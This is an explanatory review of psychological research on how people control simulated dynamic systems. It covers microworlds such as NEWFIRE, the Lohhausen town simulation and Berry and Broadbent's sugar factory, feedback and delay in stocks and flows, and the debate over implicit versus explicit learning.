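# Microworld research: how people understand and control complex dynamic systems

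## What a microworld is and why researchers built them

A microworld is a computer simulation of a system that changes over time, such as a town, factory or fishery, which participants in an experiment try to control. Since the 1970s, psychologists and management researchers have used microworlds to study how people understand and control systems that are too large, slow or dangerous to experiment on directly.

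Brehmer and Nählinder's *Achieving what cannot be done* describes NEWFIRE, a forest fire simulation that gives a fair idea of what a participant in a microworld faces. The participant plays a fire chief at a command post and looks at a map of 324 squares. Green squares are forest, a brown square in the middle is the base, and eight blue squares around it are fire-fighting units. After a while one square turns red, which means a spotter plane has reported a fire. The chief sends a unit by clicking on it and then on its destination. The unit travels one square per time step and needs a further step to get ready before it can fight the fire. Meanwhile the wind drives the fire into neighboring squares. Units that would have been enough when the chief gave the order may be too few when they arrive, so the chief has to judge how big the fire will be by then.

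### From puzzles to simulated systems

Until the early 1970s, most research on problem solving used short puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a person moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. *Complex problem solving research in North America and Europe* (Funke and Frensch, 1995) explains that such tasks appealed to researchers because the tasks had a clear best solution, people could finish them fairly quickly, and the experimenter could follow every step. Researchers assumed that the thinking they saw there was typical of how people think about real problems.

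Dörner and Funke (2017), in *Complex Problem Solving*, trace the loss of that confidence to disappointment with the "general problem solver", a computer program meant to solve any problem expressible in well-formed formulas. In practice it could handle only problems with a clear set of moves and a precise goal. Their example is correcting the matchstick sum IV = III + III by moving one stick. Anyone can check the answer, VI = III + III. In the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, by contrast, the parties do not agree on what a solution would look like, and even a two-state settlement would leave many questions open.

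North American and European researchers reacted differently. According to Funke and Frensch, the Americans largely gave up on a single theory of problem solving and studied how people become expert in particular fields such as physics, chess or writing. The Europeans stayed in the laboratory but brought in computer simulations that were new to every participant. According to Funke (2001), in *Dynamic systems as tools for analysing human judgement*, the psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues in Germany also wanted tasks that were closer to everyday problems, because they thought intelligence tests predicted poorly how people cope with such problems.

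The reasons for studying people in microworlds rather than watching real mayors and fire chiefs at work have changed little in fifty years. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Modeling of Human Adaptation in Urban Infrastructure Management under Extreme Conditions*, give them for a recent microworld in which dispatchers decide whether to suspend subway trains during a flood. Real floods are rare and dangerous, and researchers cannot stage them. Accident reports usually record the outcome but little about how the operator's strategy developed. Plotting a learning curve requires the same person to face comparable situations repeatedly.

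The American psychologist Ward Edwards described dynamic decisions in 1962, well before most of these simulations existed. A static decision is a single choice among fixed options, such as $3 for certain or an 80 percent chance of $4. In a dynamic situation, a person makes a sequence of decisions, and the environment may change because of earlier decisions, independently of them, or both. Edwards thought this made the theory of such decisions "so difficult and so much fun", in a passage that Dörner and Funke quote. Today, dynamic decision making means making a series of dependent decisions while the situation changes, both by itself and because of those decisions.

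Brehmer and Nählinder also require, following a 1991 definition, that the person make decisions in real time. The fire chief, for example, cannot pause events. Many other microworlds do not meet this condition because they advance to the next simulated week or month only after the participant enters a decision.

### What makes these systems hard

Dörner and his colleagues introduced the term *komplexes Problemlösen*, complex problem solving, in the mid-1970s. It now refers to the German-led tradition of research on how people handle systems with many linked, changing and partly hidden variables and conflicting goals. Funke and Frensch define a complex problem by the gap between a person and a task. The solver starts without knowing exactly what the present state is, what the goal requires or what stands in between, and all of these may change along the way. By this definition, the same simulation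 can be a problem for a novice but not for someone who knows it well.

Researchers in this tradition usually list five features, and Funke (2001) sets out what each demands of the participant. Complexity means that there are many variables, so the participant must reduce a mass of information to what matters. Lohhausen, the best-known German example, is a simulated town with more than 2,000 variables, and the participant plays its mayor. Connectivity means that the variables affect one another, so the mayor must watch for side effects. Dynamics means that the situation develops whether or not anyone acts, so the participant must forecast as well as react. Intransparency means that some of the situation is not immediately visible, so the participant must look for information. In *Solving Complex Problems*, Funke mentions cases where people see only symptoms and must infer the underlying state,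 and others where they could look up any figure but there are too many to read. Polytely, from the Greek for "many goals", means that the goals conflict, as they do for a manager who wants to make a lot of money but must pay high wages to find good workers.

Funke (2001) also questions the list. Complexity, if it means the number of variables, is hard to separate from connectivity. Hidden information and conflicting goals come from the experimenter, who decides what to show and what to ask for, and could do the same with a static puzzle. In NEWFIRE, for example, participants must protect the base and also put out fires as quickly as possible. These aims sometimes conflict, but the simulated fire would spread in the same way if the instructions mentioned only one of them. That leaves connections between variables and change over time as properties of the simulated system itself.

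### Stocks, flows and feedback in a bathtub

A bathtub is enough to show how both of these cause trouble. The water in the tub is a stock, a quantity that accumulates. The tap and the drain control flows, the rates at which the stock fills and empties. One rule connects them:

*stock now = stock one step ago + inflow during the step − outflow during the step*

Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000), in *Bathtub Dynamics*, use a tub that starts with 100 liters of water. For four seconds, water runs in at 75 liters a second and out at 50. Then the inflow drops to 25 while the outflow stays at 50.

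| Second | Inflow (liters) | Outflow (liters) | Water in the tub at the end (liters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 50 | 125 |
| 2 | 75 | 50 | 150 |
| 3 | 75 | 50 | 175 |
| 4 | 75 | 50 | 200 |
| 5 | 25 | 50 | 175 |
| 6 | 25 | 50 | 150 |

The arithmetic is simple, but it is easy to overlook that the water can keep rising while the inflow falls. In a second version of the task, the inflow starts at 100 liters a second and falls steadily to zero over four seconds, while the drain stays at 50 liters a second. The water rises for the first two seconds because more is coming in than going out. The level peaks at 150 liters when the two flows are equal, by which time the inflow has fallen to half its starting rate.

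Sterman writes in *Business Dynamics* that stocks give a system inertia and memory. A water level, for example, reflects everything that has flowed in and out. Goods in a warehouse and people on a payroll behave the same way. Forrester, the MIT engineer who founded the field of system dynamics, extends the idea to a person's reputation, which good and bad actions raise and lower, and to the frustration in a group.

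Now suppose that a bather controls the tap and wants 200 liters of water. The more water is missing, the further the bather opens the tap. As the water rises, the gap shrinks and the bather turns the tap down. This is feedback, in which the effect of an action on the system influences later actions or the system itself. The loop here is negative because it reduces the gap. In a positive loop, a change leads to more change in the same direction, as when each burning square of forest sets fire to its neighbors.

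Suppose the bather wants 200 liters in the tub, which starts at 100 and drains 50 liters a second. Every second, the bather sets the inflow to 50 liters a second plus half of the shortfall. The level rises to 150, then 175, then 187.5, and approaches 200 without passing it. If a longer pipe delays each new setting by two seconds, the same rule makes the level overshoot. It stays at 100 for two seconds, then climbs through 150, 200 and 250 to 275, because the bather keeps setting a high inflow before the earlier settings have taken effect. The correction overshoots too, and the level falls to about 144 before it rises again. Sterman (2002), in *System Dynamics*, gives stop-and-go traffic as an everyday case of this overshoot and oscillation. The fire-fighting experiments examine several kinds of delay separately.

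The last complication is nonlinearity, meaning that effects are often out of proportion to their causes. Once the water reaches the rim, another liter of inflow adds nothing to the tub. When the tub holds too much water, the bather can reduce the inflow only to zero, however large the excess. Sterman (2002) makes the same point about a factory, whose production cannot fall below zero no matter how many unsold goods it holds. Someone who has learned how a system responds in the middle of its range may therefore be wrong about how it responds near the limits.

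Sterman (2002) distinguishes combinatorial complexity, which comes from having many parts, from dynamic complexity, which arises as parts interact over time. The tub with the long pipe has almost no combinatorial complexity but a good deal of dynamic complexity. This matters when choosing a microworld, because a simulation with only a few variables may still be hard to control. Small systems are not necessarily a safe guide to large ones, though. Forrester warns that most of our intuition comes from very simple systems, and that we learn the wrong lessons from single feedback loops.

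Many microworlds consist of little more than several bathtub rules joined together. Funke (2001) gives an example with two variables that the participant sets, A and B, and two that respond, Y and Z:

*Y (next step) = 2 × A*

*Z (next step) = 3 × A − 2 × B + 0.5 × Y + 0.9 × Z*

The participant sees the values on the screen but not the equations. The 0.9 means that Z loses a tenth of its value at each step if left alone. If every value starts at zero and the participant sets A to 10 for one step, Y jumps to 20 and Z to 30. One step later, with A back at zero, Y returns to zero but Z rises to 37, because it keeps 27 of its 30 and gains another 10 through Y. A participant who expects immediate effects could easily attribute that rise to something else.

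### Who built them, and what they wanted to know

Four groups of researchers did most of the work in this field, and their microworlds look quite different because the groups asked different questions.

According to Funke and Frensch, Dörner's group in Germany wanted to study how thinking, motivation and social factors interact when someone is in charge of a very large and obscure system. A large simulation suited that purpose. Dörner argued that a microworld should condense reality, whereas the classical experiment reduces it to a few factors.

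In Britain, Donald Broadbent came to simulations from research on memory. He and his colleagues asked whether people can learn to control something without being aware of what they have learned. To test this, they needed systems whose mathematics they knew exactly, and they used small simulations, including a transport system and a sugar factory.

The Swedish work, led by Berndt Brehmer, took up Edwards's term and concentrated on the task, especially on feedback and its delays. NEWFIRE, which comes from this research, lets the experimenter change the speed of the units or the time they need to put out a fire while keeping everything else the same. In *An Approach for Understanding Learning and Decision Making in Complex Dynamic Systems*, Elg (1996) says the general aim is to draw conclusions about the nature of tasks and about how people differ in learning and making decisions.

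System dynamics is older than the other three and began outside psychology. Forrester developed it at MIT in the 1950s from engineering control theory, to model companies and other social systems on a computer. Sterman describes its central puzzle as "policy resistance", the tendency of a system to defeat well-meant interventions. For example, new roads built to relieve congestion have brought more traffic. Practitioners call their simulations management flight simulators and use them to teach, to test policies, and to study the participants.

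### Measuring control and measuring knowledge

In any microworld, researchers can assess how well a participant controls the system and what the participant can say about how it works. In *Dealing with Dynamic Systems*, Funke assesses these in separate phases. Participants first explore an unfamiliar system freely, and the experimenter occasionally asks them to draw what they think affects what. They then receive target values and try to reach and hold them.

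How researchers score control depends on the microworld. In NEWFIRE, the main measure is the number of squares lost to fire. Where there are target values, researchers commonly square the distance from the target at each step, average the squares and take the square root. Funke criticizes this measure because participants who understand the system all score near zero, while the scores of those who don't vary enormously depending on where their guesses push the system, so large differences in score may mean nothing. His remedy is to take the logarithm, so that missing the target by 100,000 instead of 10,000 counts no more than missing it by 10 instead of 1. Lohhausen and similar microworlds are harder to score because nobody knows the best possible way to run such a town, so researchers have no fixed standard of success.

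Knowledge is harder to measure. Most studies use a questionnaire after the task to collect what participants can state about how the system works, usually called verbalizable knowledge. Funke instead has participants draw causal diagrams, with an arrow for every influence they suspect. An arrow may show only that two variables are connected, or it may also show whether the influence is positive or negative, or even its exact weight. Some people draw an arrow on the slightest suspicion and others only when they are sure, so the score subtracts false arrows from correct ones, with a correction for guessing.

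Funke admits that other problems have no solution yet. A participant may hold several models of the system at once, or may leave out something that seems too obvious to mention, such as that a variable stays constant if nobody touches it. A wrong model can also work well enough. Someone who believes that only the tap affects the level of the bath, and has never noticed the drain, may keep the water at the right level as long as the drain runs at a steady rate. Their control score would not reveal the mistake, although their diagram would lose marks for the missing arrow.

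## Governing the simulated town of Lohhausen

Dörner, Kreuzig, Reither and Stäudel published their experiment with Lohhausen, a simulated town with more than 2,000 variables, as a book in 1983, after about five years of work.

Lohhausen followed a smaller simulation called Tanaland, set in a fictional African region and built from about 50 variables. Twelve students acted as advisers and tried to improve the lives of the local farmers and herders. Their average IQ was 122 and they worked hard, but almost all of them wrecked a system that had been stable when they took over, as Funke (1986) recounts in *Komplexes Problemlösen*. Dörner and his colleagues concluded that the students lacked the mental tools for very complex systems. Their Lohhausen study had 48 participants.

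### Ten years in office

Each of the 48 participants played the mayor and was told only to make sure that the town would prosper. The mayor could change taxes, housing policy, working conditions, leisure facilities and much else. Funke (1993), in *Microworlds Based on Linear Equation Systems*, calls the role "omnipotent mayor", since no council or voters could block the mayor's decisions. Dörner and Funke report that participants governed for ten simulated years in ten hours, while Buchner (1995), in *Basic Topics and Approaches to the Study of Complex Problem Solving*, reports eight two-hour sessions.

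The mayors worked through an experimenter, who answered their questions and typed their decisions into the computer. A general question got a general answer, so a mayor who wanted details had to ask for them. The mayors also received no list of possible measures. According to Dörner's Berlin lecture of January 1983, *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität*, the briefing mixed important problems, such as widespread youth unemployment and poor transport links to the surrounding area, with trivial ones, such as a swimming pool that needed new tiles. The researchers recorded what the mayors asked, decided and said while thinking aloud, and later counted how often each kind of remark or action occurred.

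To rank the mayors, the researchers combined objective and subjective measures of success into one overall score. They then compared the twelve best mayors with the twelve worst. Funke reports that the worst group's towns did worse on many measures, including the money held by the town, its bank and its factory, and the numbers of residents and unemployed people. The best group was far from perfect, since people who knew the simulation could reach higher values on some variables.

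It is unclear how much the score means. Funke asks what the sum of a town's employees, energy use and money in the bank would measure. In 1986 he had also complained that the researchers never dealt with measurement error, so it was unclear whether the same person would get a similar score a second time. Intelligence test scores hardly predicted the ranking, and two kinds of training that the researchers gave some of the mayors did not improve control of the town.

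### How the best and worst mayors behaved

A mayor who has to make a town "prosper" must first work out what that means. Dörner says that some participants did so and arrived at clear priorities. Others worked like a repair service, taking up the most conspicuous problem and dropping it as soon as a more conspicuous one appeared. The way good mayors divided their decisions among the areas of town life correlated fairly highly from one session to the next. The correlations were low for bad mayors because their priorities kept changing.

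The bad mayors also made fewer decisions, both in total and for each goal. Good mayors backed up a main measure with supporting ones, for example by arranging finance as well as construction to relieve a housing shortage, while bad mayors tended to make isolated decisions. Good mayors also saved most of their decisions for the end of a session, after they had thought things through, whereas bad mayors spread theirs over the whole session.

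Good mayors stayed with a topic for a long time, went into detail and came back to the main question. Some bad mayors jumped from topic to topic, which Dörner calls thematic vagabonding, while others concentrated on one small problem. Both habits left most of the town unattended. Bad mayors also less often considered whether their way of working made sense.

At the start, good and bad mayors asked similar questions. Later, the good ones asked fewer but more detailed questions. They were also more likely to repeat an answer in their own words. For instance, a good mayor who heard that 353 apprentices had no training place might say, "Aha, so 353 school leavers without a training place!"

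Dörner later described such experiments for general readers in *The Logic of Failure*, published in English in 1996. The English edition calls the town Greenvale, according to a passage quoted on the blog Isegoria. *In 2020 resolve to ask why*, an article by the consultancy Red Team Thinking, cites the book's observation that good decision makers asked "Why?" A mayor of Lohhausen who asks why unemployment is rising, rather than only what the figure is, may learn which other variable to change. The article adds that good decision makers were willing to try different approaches until one worked, and that bad ones failed to foresee the indirect consequences of their actions.

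### The emergency reaction

Some participants in Dörner's simulations reacted in ways that had little to do with solving the problem. One answered a fall in factory output by threatening to execute workers for "sabotage". Another, when told of a famine, said people would just have to tighten their belts and suffer for their grandchildren. Others developed headaches, forgot their appointments or wanted to discuss the experiment's purpose with the experimenter. Dörner reports that such aggression and avoidance were significantly more common among participants who performed badly.

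He explains this with what he and his colleagues call the emergency reaction of the intellectual system. The explanation starts from the fact that a mayor has many intentions but can pursue only one at a time. Each intention has a "selection pressure", and the one with the highest pressure takes control. In outline, the pressure is the smaller of two quantities:

*w / (1 + e^(−a(t − T)))* and *w / (1 + e^(−b(T − t)))*

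Here *w* is the importance of the intention, *t* is the present moment and *T* is the deadline. The first quantity rises as the deadline approaches and the second falls as it passes, so the pressure peaks around the deadline. The values of *a* and *b* depend on how effective the person expects to be. The pressure stays high until the job is done if the work goes well, but if it goes badly, the pressure drops and the person may turn to another intention. By changing only the expected effectiveness, Dörner could make the model simulate someone who works calmly through problems, hops between them or gets stuck in details.

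The emergency reaction sets in when this expectation falls so low that the person feels helpless. Dörner describes two changes. First, the person thinks less and acts sooner, taking the first option that seems usable. With no time to coordinate measures or invent new ones, the person falls back on habit and makes unrelated attempts. The person also stops revising old beliefs in light of new experience, since that too takes thought. Second, the person becomes more likely to attack, flee or give up, which are responses that fit almost any situation. Dörner sets the relative frequency of these responses at one minus the expected effectiveness. He assumes that people tend to attack while they still have a fair hope of success, and to flee or give up as that hope disappears.

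Dörner and Funke describe the same reaction but focus more on the person's guesses about the system, which become more sweeping and less well tested. The person also reflects less, takes more risks and breaks more rules. A later version of the theory, which Buchner summarizes, explains how this state reinforces itself. Constant switching between intentions leaves too little time for each, so the work gets worse. Failure then adds another intention, to find out what went wrong, which competes with the rest and causes still more switching.

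Dörner regards the reaction as a relic, because acting fast and without much thought makes more sense when a saber-toothed tiger attacks than when danger signals arrive by telex or on a screen. He had turned the theory into a computer program whose behavior looked human to him. He left it to later research to test whether the program could predict what a particular person would do.

### Comparing winners and losers afterward

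Nearly all the evidence on good and bad mayors comes from comparing the two ends of the ranking. Dörner says in his lecture that he does this for clarity, and the comparison shows vividly how widely people differ. But it leaves out the 24 mayors in the middle, so it can't show whether making a few more decisions generally went with a slightly better town or whether only the very worst mayors stood out. Differences between the extremes are also likely to be larger than those between two typical mayors.

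A more serious problem is that the researchers sorted the mayors by how their towns turned out and then looked back at what each mayor had done. A failing town may change how its mayor behaves. If the factory is losing money, housing is short and unemployment is rising, the mayor has more emergencies to jump between and more reason to feel helpless. Dörner found that the two groups asked similar questions at first and diverged only later, which is equally consistent with this explanation and with the good mayors learning faster what to ask. Funke adds that a participant's early experiment can push this kind of microworld into a state that even sensible decisions cannot repair. Two equally able mayors could then end up in opposite groups.

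Self-confidence correlated substantially with success in Lohhausen, and the researchers treated it as a sign that a person could cope with unfamiliar situations. However, Buchner points out that they measured it after the task, when the mayors already knew how things had gone. Funke used a related questionnaire on people's sense of control and found much larger correlations when participants filled it in after the task than before it. Buchner also suggests that confidence may have helped in Lohhausen because participants had to put every question and order through another person.

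Good mayors reflected more on their own thinking, but this does not show that reflection made them better mayors. In two experiments with other microworlds in the 1980s, Putz-Osterloh had people answer questions about their own approach, such as whether they had a precise goal, but this did not improve their control. Some later results are more favorable. *Improving dynamic decision making through training and self-reflection* (Donovan, Güss and Naslund, 2015) cites an experiment in which people fighting simulated fires did better after answering three questions about what they understood and what they would change.

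With so many recorded behaviors and only 48 people, some differences would probably turn up by chance. Funke (1995), in *Experimental Research on Complex Problem Solving*, considers such searches through data useful at best for generating hypotheses. On that view, the Lohhausen study describes how its most and least successful mayors behaved, but it cannot show whether a bad mayor's town would have done better if the mayor had made more decisions or stayed with one topic longer.

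### Twenty-four errors

Nearly forty years after Lohhausen, Dörner and Güss used three other simulations to revisit the question of what goes wrong (*Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making*, 2022). In Choco Fine, which has more than 1,000 variables, 75 German and Austrian managers on training courses ran a chocolate company in Vienna. In Winfire, 535 students from five countries protected towns from forest fires. In Moro, 114 German and American students advised a tribe of semi-nomadic herders in the Sahel.

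The two researchers watched people play, took notes and collected the errors they saw. They then sorted the errors by the stage of problem solving at which each occurred.

| Stage | Errors | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the problem | 4 | Leaving the fire trucks where they are because nothing is burning yet |
| Setting goals | 2 | Seeing no need for more pasture because there is enough for the present herd |
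| Gathering information | 3 | Studying the figures for so long that there is little time left to act |
| Explaining and predicting | 6 | Copying a rival's chocolate although the rival has different customers |
| Planning, deciding and acting | 7 | Fighting one fire while two others spread |
| Checking results | 2 | Paying for a campaign and never looking at its effects |

One team in Moro was spraying insecticide against the tsetse fly, which endangers the cattle. The fly count rose from about 30,000 to 30,500 in a year, so the team decided that spraying was useless and stopped. The flies then multiplied, with catastrophic results for the herd. Like an open bathtub drain, the insecticide had been removing flies about as fast as new ones arrived, but the team took the steady count to mean that it was removing none.

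A team in Choco Fine could not understand why nut chocolate sold poorly when demand was high and the factory was making plenty. They decided a competitor must have offered the dealers a better deal. But the production table showed that the factory had made nut chocolate only in the second half of the month, so there had been none to sell in the first half.

Entrenchment, which resembles the mayors' retreat into small problems, took up a lot of time. Some groups, given three hours to manage 24 simulated months, spent the first 90 minutes gathering information before they decided anything. Dörner and Güss suspect that making tables and doing sums helps people feel competent and delays the moment when they might fail.

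They extend this idea to the whole list. In their theory, called PSI after the Greek letter, they picture a person's needs for affiliation, certainty and competence as three tanks. A smile or a word of approval helps fill the affiliation tank, and a prediction that comes true helps fill the certainty tank. Any success helps fill the competence tank, even one unrelated to the task, such as shouting someone into silence. When the competence tank runs low, arousal rises, and the person decides faster and thinks more crudely about side effects and the long term. The person also tries to refill the tank, for example by doing something dramatic, ignoring bad news or escaping into a manageable detail. These bring quick relief, so people keep doing them even though they make the problem worse.

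Dörner and Güss conclude that the errors were caused mainly by motivation and emotion, and less by limits on thinking, but their observations do not establish this. They did not measure how competent participants felt, and they usually introduce the motive for an error with "probably" or "could be". The nut chocolate team may just have overlooked a line in a table. Dörner had stressed in 1983 how little new information people can process at once, and a simulation with 1,000 variables would strain that capacity even in someone with no fear of failure.

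The list also includes opposite faults, such as planning too much or too little, and looking too closely or not closely enough. Dörner and Güss accept that some of these behaviors are errors in one situation and sensible in another. An observer therefore needs to know what the situation required, and it is easy to infer that from the result. They also did not count how often each error occurred, so the list cannot show which errors matter most. In a separate study of Winfire, Güss, Tuason and Orduña (2015) did count errors, and found that people made fewer with practice and that the number of errors predicted how well they did.

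To test the motivational theory, researchers would need to measure or change people's sense of competence before the errors occur. The closest evidence that Buchner reviews comes from a questionnaire on how confident people are of coping with new situations. People with higher scores tended to control Moro better, but not a much simpler simulation of a cold-storage depot.

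## Running a sugar factory without being able to explain it

In 1984, Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent of Oxford University introduced a simulated sugar factory. Unlike Lohhausen, it has only two variables, and its rule fits on one line. People get better at running it with practice, but not at answering questions about how it works. Psychologists have argued ever since about whether this means the learning is unconscious.

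### One line of arithmetic

In each round, the player decides how many workers to employ, from 100 to 1,200. The target is 9,000 tons of sugar. If workers are counted in hundreds and sugar in thousands of tons, both run from 1 to 12. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give the rule as:

*output now = 2 × workforce now − last output*

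Any output below 1 becomes 1, and any output above 12 becomes 12. On about two thirds of the rounds, the computer also moves the output up or down by one unit at random. The player sees past outputs on a graph but does not see the rule.

The factory starts with an output of 6, and the target is 9. If the player sets the workforce to 9 to match the target, the next output, leaving the random shifts aside, is 18 − 6 = 12, which is too much. If the player keeps the workforce at 9, the output after that is 18 − 12 = 6, and it continues to alternate between 12 and 6. A workforce of 9 produces the target output only when output is already 9.

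Dienes and Fahey point out in *The role of implicit memory in controlling a dynamic system* that the solution is to choose a workforce halfway between the current output and the target. If the target is 9 and the current output is 7, the player needs a workforce of 8, because 2 × 8 − 7 = 9. If the current output is 11, the player needs a workforce of 10, because 2 × 10 − 11 = 9.

From an output of 6, however, the halfway point is 7.5, which the player cannot enter. A workforce of 7 gives an output of 8, and a workforce of 8 gives 10. The player can never hit 9 exactly from an even output, because twice a whole number minus an even number is always even. Berry and Broadbent allowed for the random shifts by counting 8, 9 and 10 as on target, but even a perfect player will sometimes miss. After an odd output, the player can aim at 9, and any random shift leaves the result within the range. After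 an even output, the player has to aim at 8 or 10, and one time in three the shift pushes the result to 7 or 11. In the long run, about half of all outputs are even, so a perfect player misses about one round in six, or five in a block of 30.

### What practice and instruction changed

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, ran three experiments. They gave participants a written questionnaire after the task. One typical question gave a workforce of 600 and an output of 6,000 tons, and asked what would happen if the next workforce was 900. (The answer is 12,000 tons.)

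They also used a second task with the same equation. Participants talked to a computer person called Clegg, whose attitude could take any of twelve values from Very Rude to Loving. They replied with attitudes from the same list and tried to make Clegg Very Friendly and keep him that way. Geddes (1997), in *The effects of learning goals on implicit and explicit learning*, notes that Clegg overreacts. Very Friendly is ninth on the scale and Polite is sixth, so a participant who answers a Polite Clegg with Very Friendly gets Loving, just as setting the workforce at 900 when output is 6,000 tons raises output to 12,000.

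Practice improved people's control of these systems but not their answers to questions about them. Verbal instruction helped people answer more questions correctly, but they controlled the system no better. Thinking aloud alone had no effect on either, but when people received the instruction and also thought aloud while working, their control improved. Perhaps having to talk made them apply the instruction to each decision instead of setting it aside.

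This is a dissociation, a finding that two abilities respond differently to practice or teaching. Berry and Broadbent also found that people who were better at control tended to be worse at answering questions. They calculated ten correlations between the two scores under different conditions. According to Buchner and colleagues, nine were negative, and the average was −0.31. The average was significantly below zero, but only one of the individual correlations was, and they ranged from −0.80 to 0.21.

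### Two ways of learning?

To explain such results, Broadbent and his colleagues proposed two modes of learning. In the explicit mode, a person picks out a few features that seem important, makes an effort to test ideas about them and can report the result. In the implicit mode, the person passively learns which events go together, without selecting any of them, and cannot easily put the result into words. Hayes and Broadbent argued in 1988 that the two modes can interfere with each other, which would explain why good controllers gave worse answers.

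In experiments published the same year, Berry and Broadbent, and also Hayes and Broadbent, compared two new computer persons. The easy one's attitude was always about two steps cooler than whatever the participant had just said, while the hard one responded in the same way to what the participant had said one round earlier. The best policy for both is to answer two steps more warmly than the target every time, but the delay makes it much harder to see what causes what. People who dealt with the easy person could state the rule afterward, but those who dealt with the hard one generally could not. Both teams of researchers took this to mean that people learn an obvious relationship explicitly and a hidden one implicitly.

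Green and Shanks tested this claim in five experiments in 1993 and found no convincing evidence of two separate systems. They thought the hard person was simply more difficult to learn about, so people learned less of everything. Buchner and colleagues cite their conclusion in support of their own.

Difficulty may still affect what people learn. Dienes and Fahey gave 48 people practice, then showed them individual situations and asked for the best response to each. Participants who had dealt with the easy person also did well in situations they had never met, which suggests that they had found a rule. Those who had dealt with the hard person did no better than chance in new situations, so they seem to have remembered what worked in particular cases. Both sets of results would make sense if people find the rule when it is easy enough and otherwise rely on remembered cases. This explanation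 would not require two learning systems that interfere with each other.

### Do good controllers simply see less?

Buchner and colleagues, who included Berry, looked for a simpler explanation of the negative correlations. They wrote out the factory as a table with a row for each of the 12 possible outputs, a column for each of the 12 workforce sizes, and the next output in each of the 144 cells. Players encounter one cell in each round of the game, and most of the questions afterward are about cells from all over the table.

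Good controllers keep the output near 9, so they see the same few cells of the table repeatedly, while bad controllers see more of it. Some bad controllers may therefore answer more questions correctly just because their experience is more varied. Berry and Broadbent asked participants to control the factory from the first round, which left good controllers little opportunity to explore. Funke's separate exploration phase avoids this problem.

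In the first experiment to test this idea, 38 students in Bonn ran the factory for two blocks of 30 rounds and then answered 12 questions. In the second, 81 students played three blocks of 20 rounds and answered 24 questions. Some kept the same target throughout, while others got a new target in each block.

| Group | Different transitions seen and control | Different transitions seen and correct answers | Control and correct answers |
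|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, second block | −0.40 | 0.37 | −0.10 |
| Second experiment, same target | −0.47 | 0.33 | −0.21 |
| Second experiment, changing target | −0.20 | −0.22 | 0.00 |

A transition here is a step from one output to the next with a particular workforce, which corresponds to one cell of the table. In the first two rows, people who saw more transitions controlled the factory worse and answered more questions correctly, as the explanation predicts. In the first experiment, participants correctly answered 56 percent of the questions about transitions they had seen and 39 percent of those about transitions they had not. The first block did not show the full pattern, because the number of transitions there had practically no correlation with control.

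The correlations between control and answers were weak, and neither was significantly below zero. Buchner and colleagues suspected that two kinds of player were hiding a negative correlation. Some had learned almost nothing and did badly on both measures, while others had understood the factory and did well on both. A statistical analysis identified ten such students among the 38. Among the other 28, control and answers correlated at −0.73. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing people who score high on both measures or low on both tends to produce a negative correlation among the rest. But the analysis didn't use the number of transitions to sort the students, and among these 28 that number correlated at −0.67 with control and 0.64 with correct answers.

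Buchner and colleagues expected that students whose target kept changing would see more of the table and so answer more questions correctly. These students did see more transitions, 39.5 on average compared with 31.1 for the group with one target, but they answered only 8.2 of the 24 questions correctly, compared with 9.7. They even did worse on transitions they had seen than on those they had not. They were relatively good at questions about extreme workforces, where a simple rule works. Employing 1,200 people gives the maximum output and employing 100 gives the minimum, whatever came before. Buchner and colleagues suggest that these students had met too many different transitions to remember each one.

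That explanation is plausible, but they came up with it after seeing the result. Changing the target was also the only part of the two experiments that deliberately altered how much people saw, and its effect was the opposite of what they predicted. The correlations therefore show that more varied experience can go with better answers, but not that it will usually produce them.

In Geddes's experiments, people who tried to control Clegg generally could not state the rule, as in 1984, but people he told to look for the pattern could. The second group might have learned the rule only because they tried more varied responses. So Geddes had new participants look for the pattern while watching interactions produced by people who had tried to control Clegg, and they still learned the rule. A narrow range of experience therefore need not prevent people from understanding the system, and their goal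 also matters.

Buchner and colleagues say that their argument applies only to the negative correlations. It removes the main reason for thinking that learning to control a system interferes with learning to describe it, but it does not explain why instruction improved people's answers without improving their control.

### Teaching someone else

A questionnaire may miss much of what a player knows. Another way to find out is to ask the player to teach someone else, as Stanley, Mathews and colleagues did in 1989 with Clegg and other tasks. After every ten rounds, players gave complete instructions, which new players then tried to follow. According to Dienes and Fahey, a player's control could improve suddenly, but the instructions helped new players only if they were given at least four blocks, or forty rounds, after the improvement.

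Compared with the negative correlations, this is better evidence that people can learn to control a system before they can explain it. It also suggests that they eventually become able to explain some of it, since the later instructions did help. But the method depends on the new player being able to use what the first player says, and Berry and Broadbent had already found that correct verbal instruction did not improve control by itself. Someone who understood the system could therefore still give useless instructions because they did not know how to turn that understanding into advice.

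Stanley and his colleagues also thought that players might leave out what they actually relied on. Asked for advice about Clegg, a player may say that people are polite if you are polite to them, because this everyday idea is easier to put into words than a set of remembered exchanges. In another experiment, they gave people a simple rule of thumb for choosing their responses, which improved their control. An instruction about what to do next may be easier to apply than a description of how the system works. A player following "Go halfway between the current output and the target" knows what to enter, but one given the factory's equation still has to work that out.

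In *Verbalizable knowledge and skilled task performance*, Sanderson (1989) examined when control of a system and verbal knowledge of it go together and when they do not. In four experiments, people worked by trial and error on equations whose form they did not know. Buchner and colleagues cite this work when they argue that a person with enough practice may discover something like the factory's equation, and will then do well on tests of both control and verbal knowledge. On this view, people in a study that stops after 60 rounds may be able to control the system a little but not yet have worked out why.

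Marescaux (1997) returned to the sugar factory in *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?* and concluded that what players learn is accessible to consciousness, whether researchers judge this by what people say or by more objective tests. He found little support for the strong dissociation that earlier researchers had proposed.

### What the players know

Much of the disagreement is about what should count as evidence that someone lacks conscious knowledge. Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, require any test to cover the same information that people use to do the task, and to be sensitive enough to detect everything they consciously know. The 1984 questionnaire may fail both requirements. A player who has learned what to do when output is 7 may not know what 300 workers would produce when output is 11, and would never need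 to know.

The answers were also better than one would expect from players who cannot explain anything. In the first experiment by Buchner and colleagues, students got an average of five of the 12 questions right. Because an answer within one unit counted as correct, guessing at random among the 12 possible outputs would have produced at most three correct answers on average.

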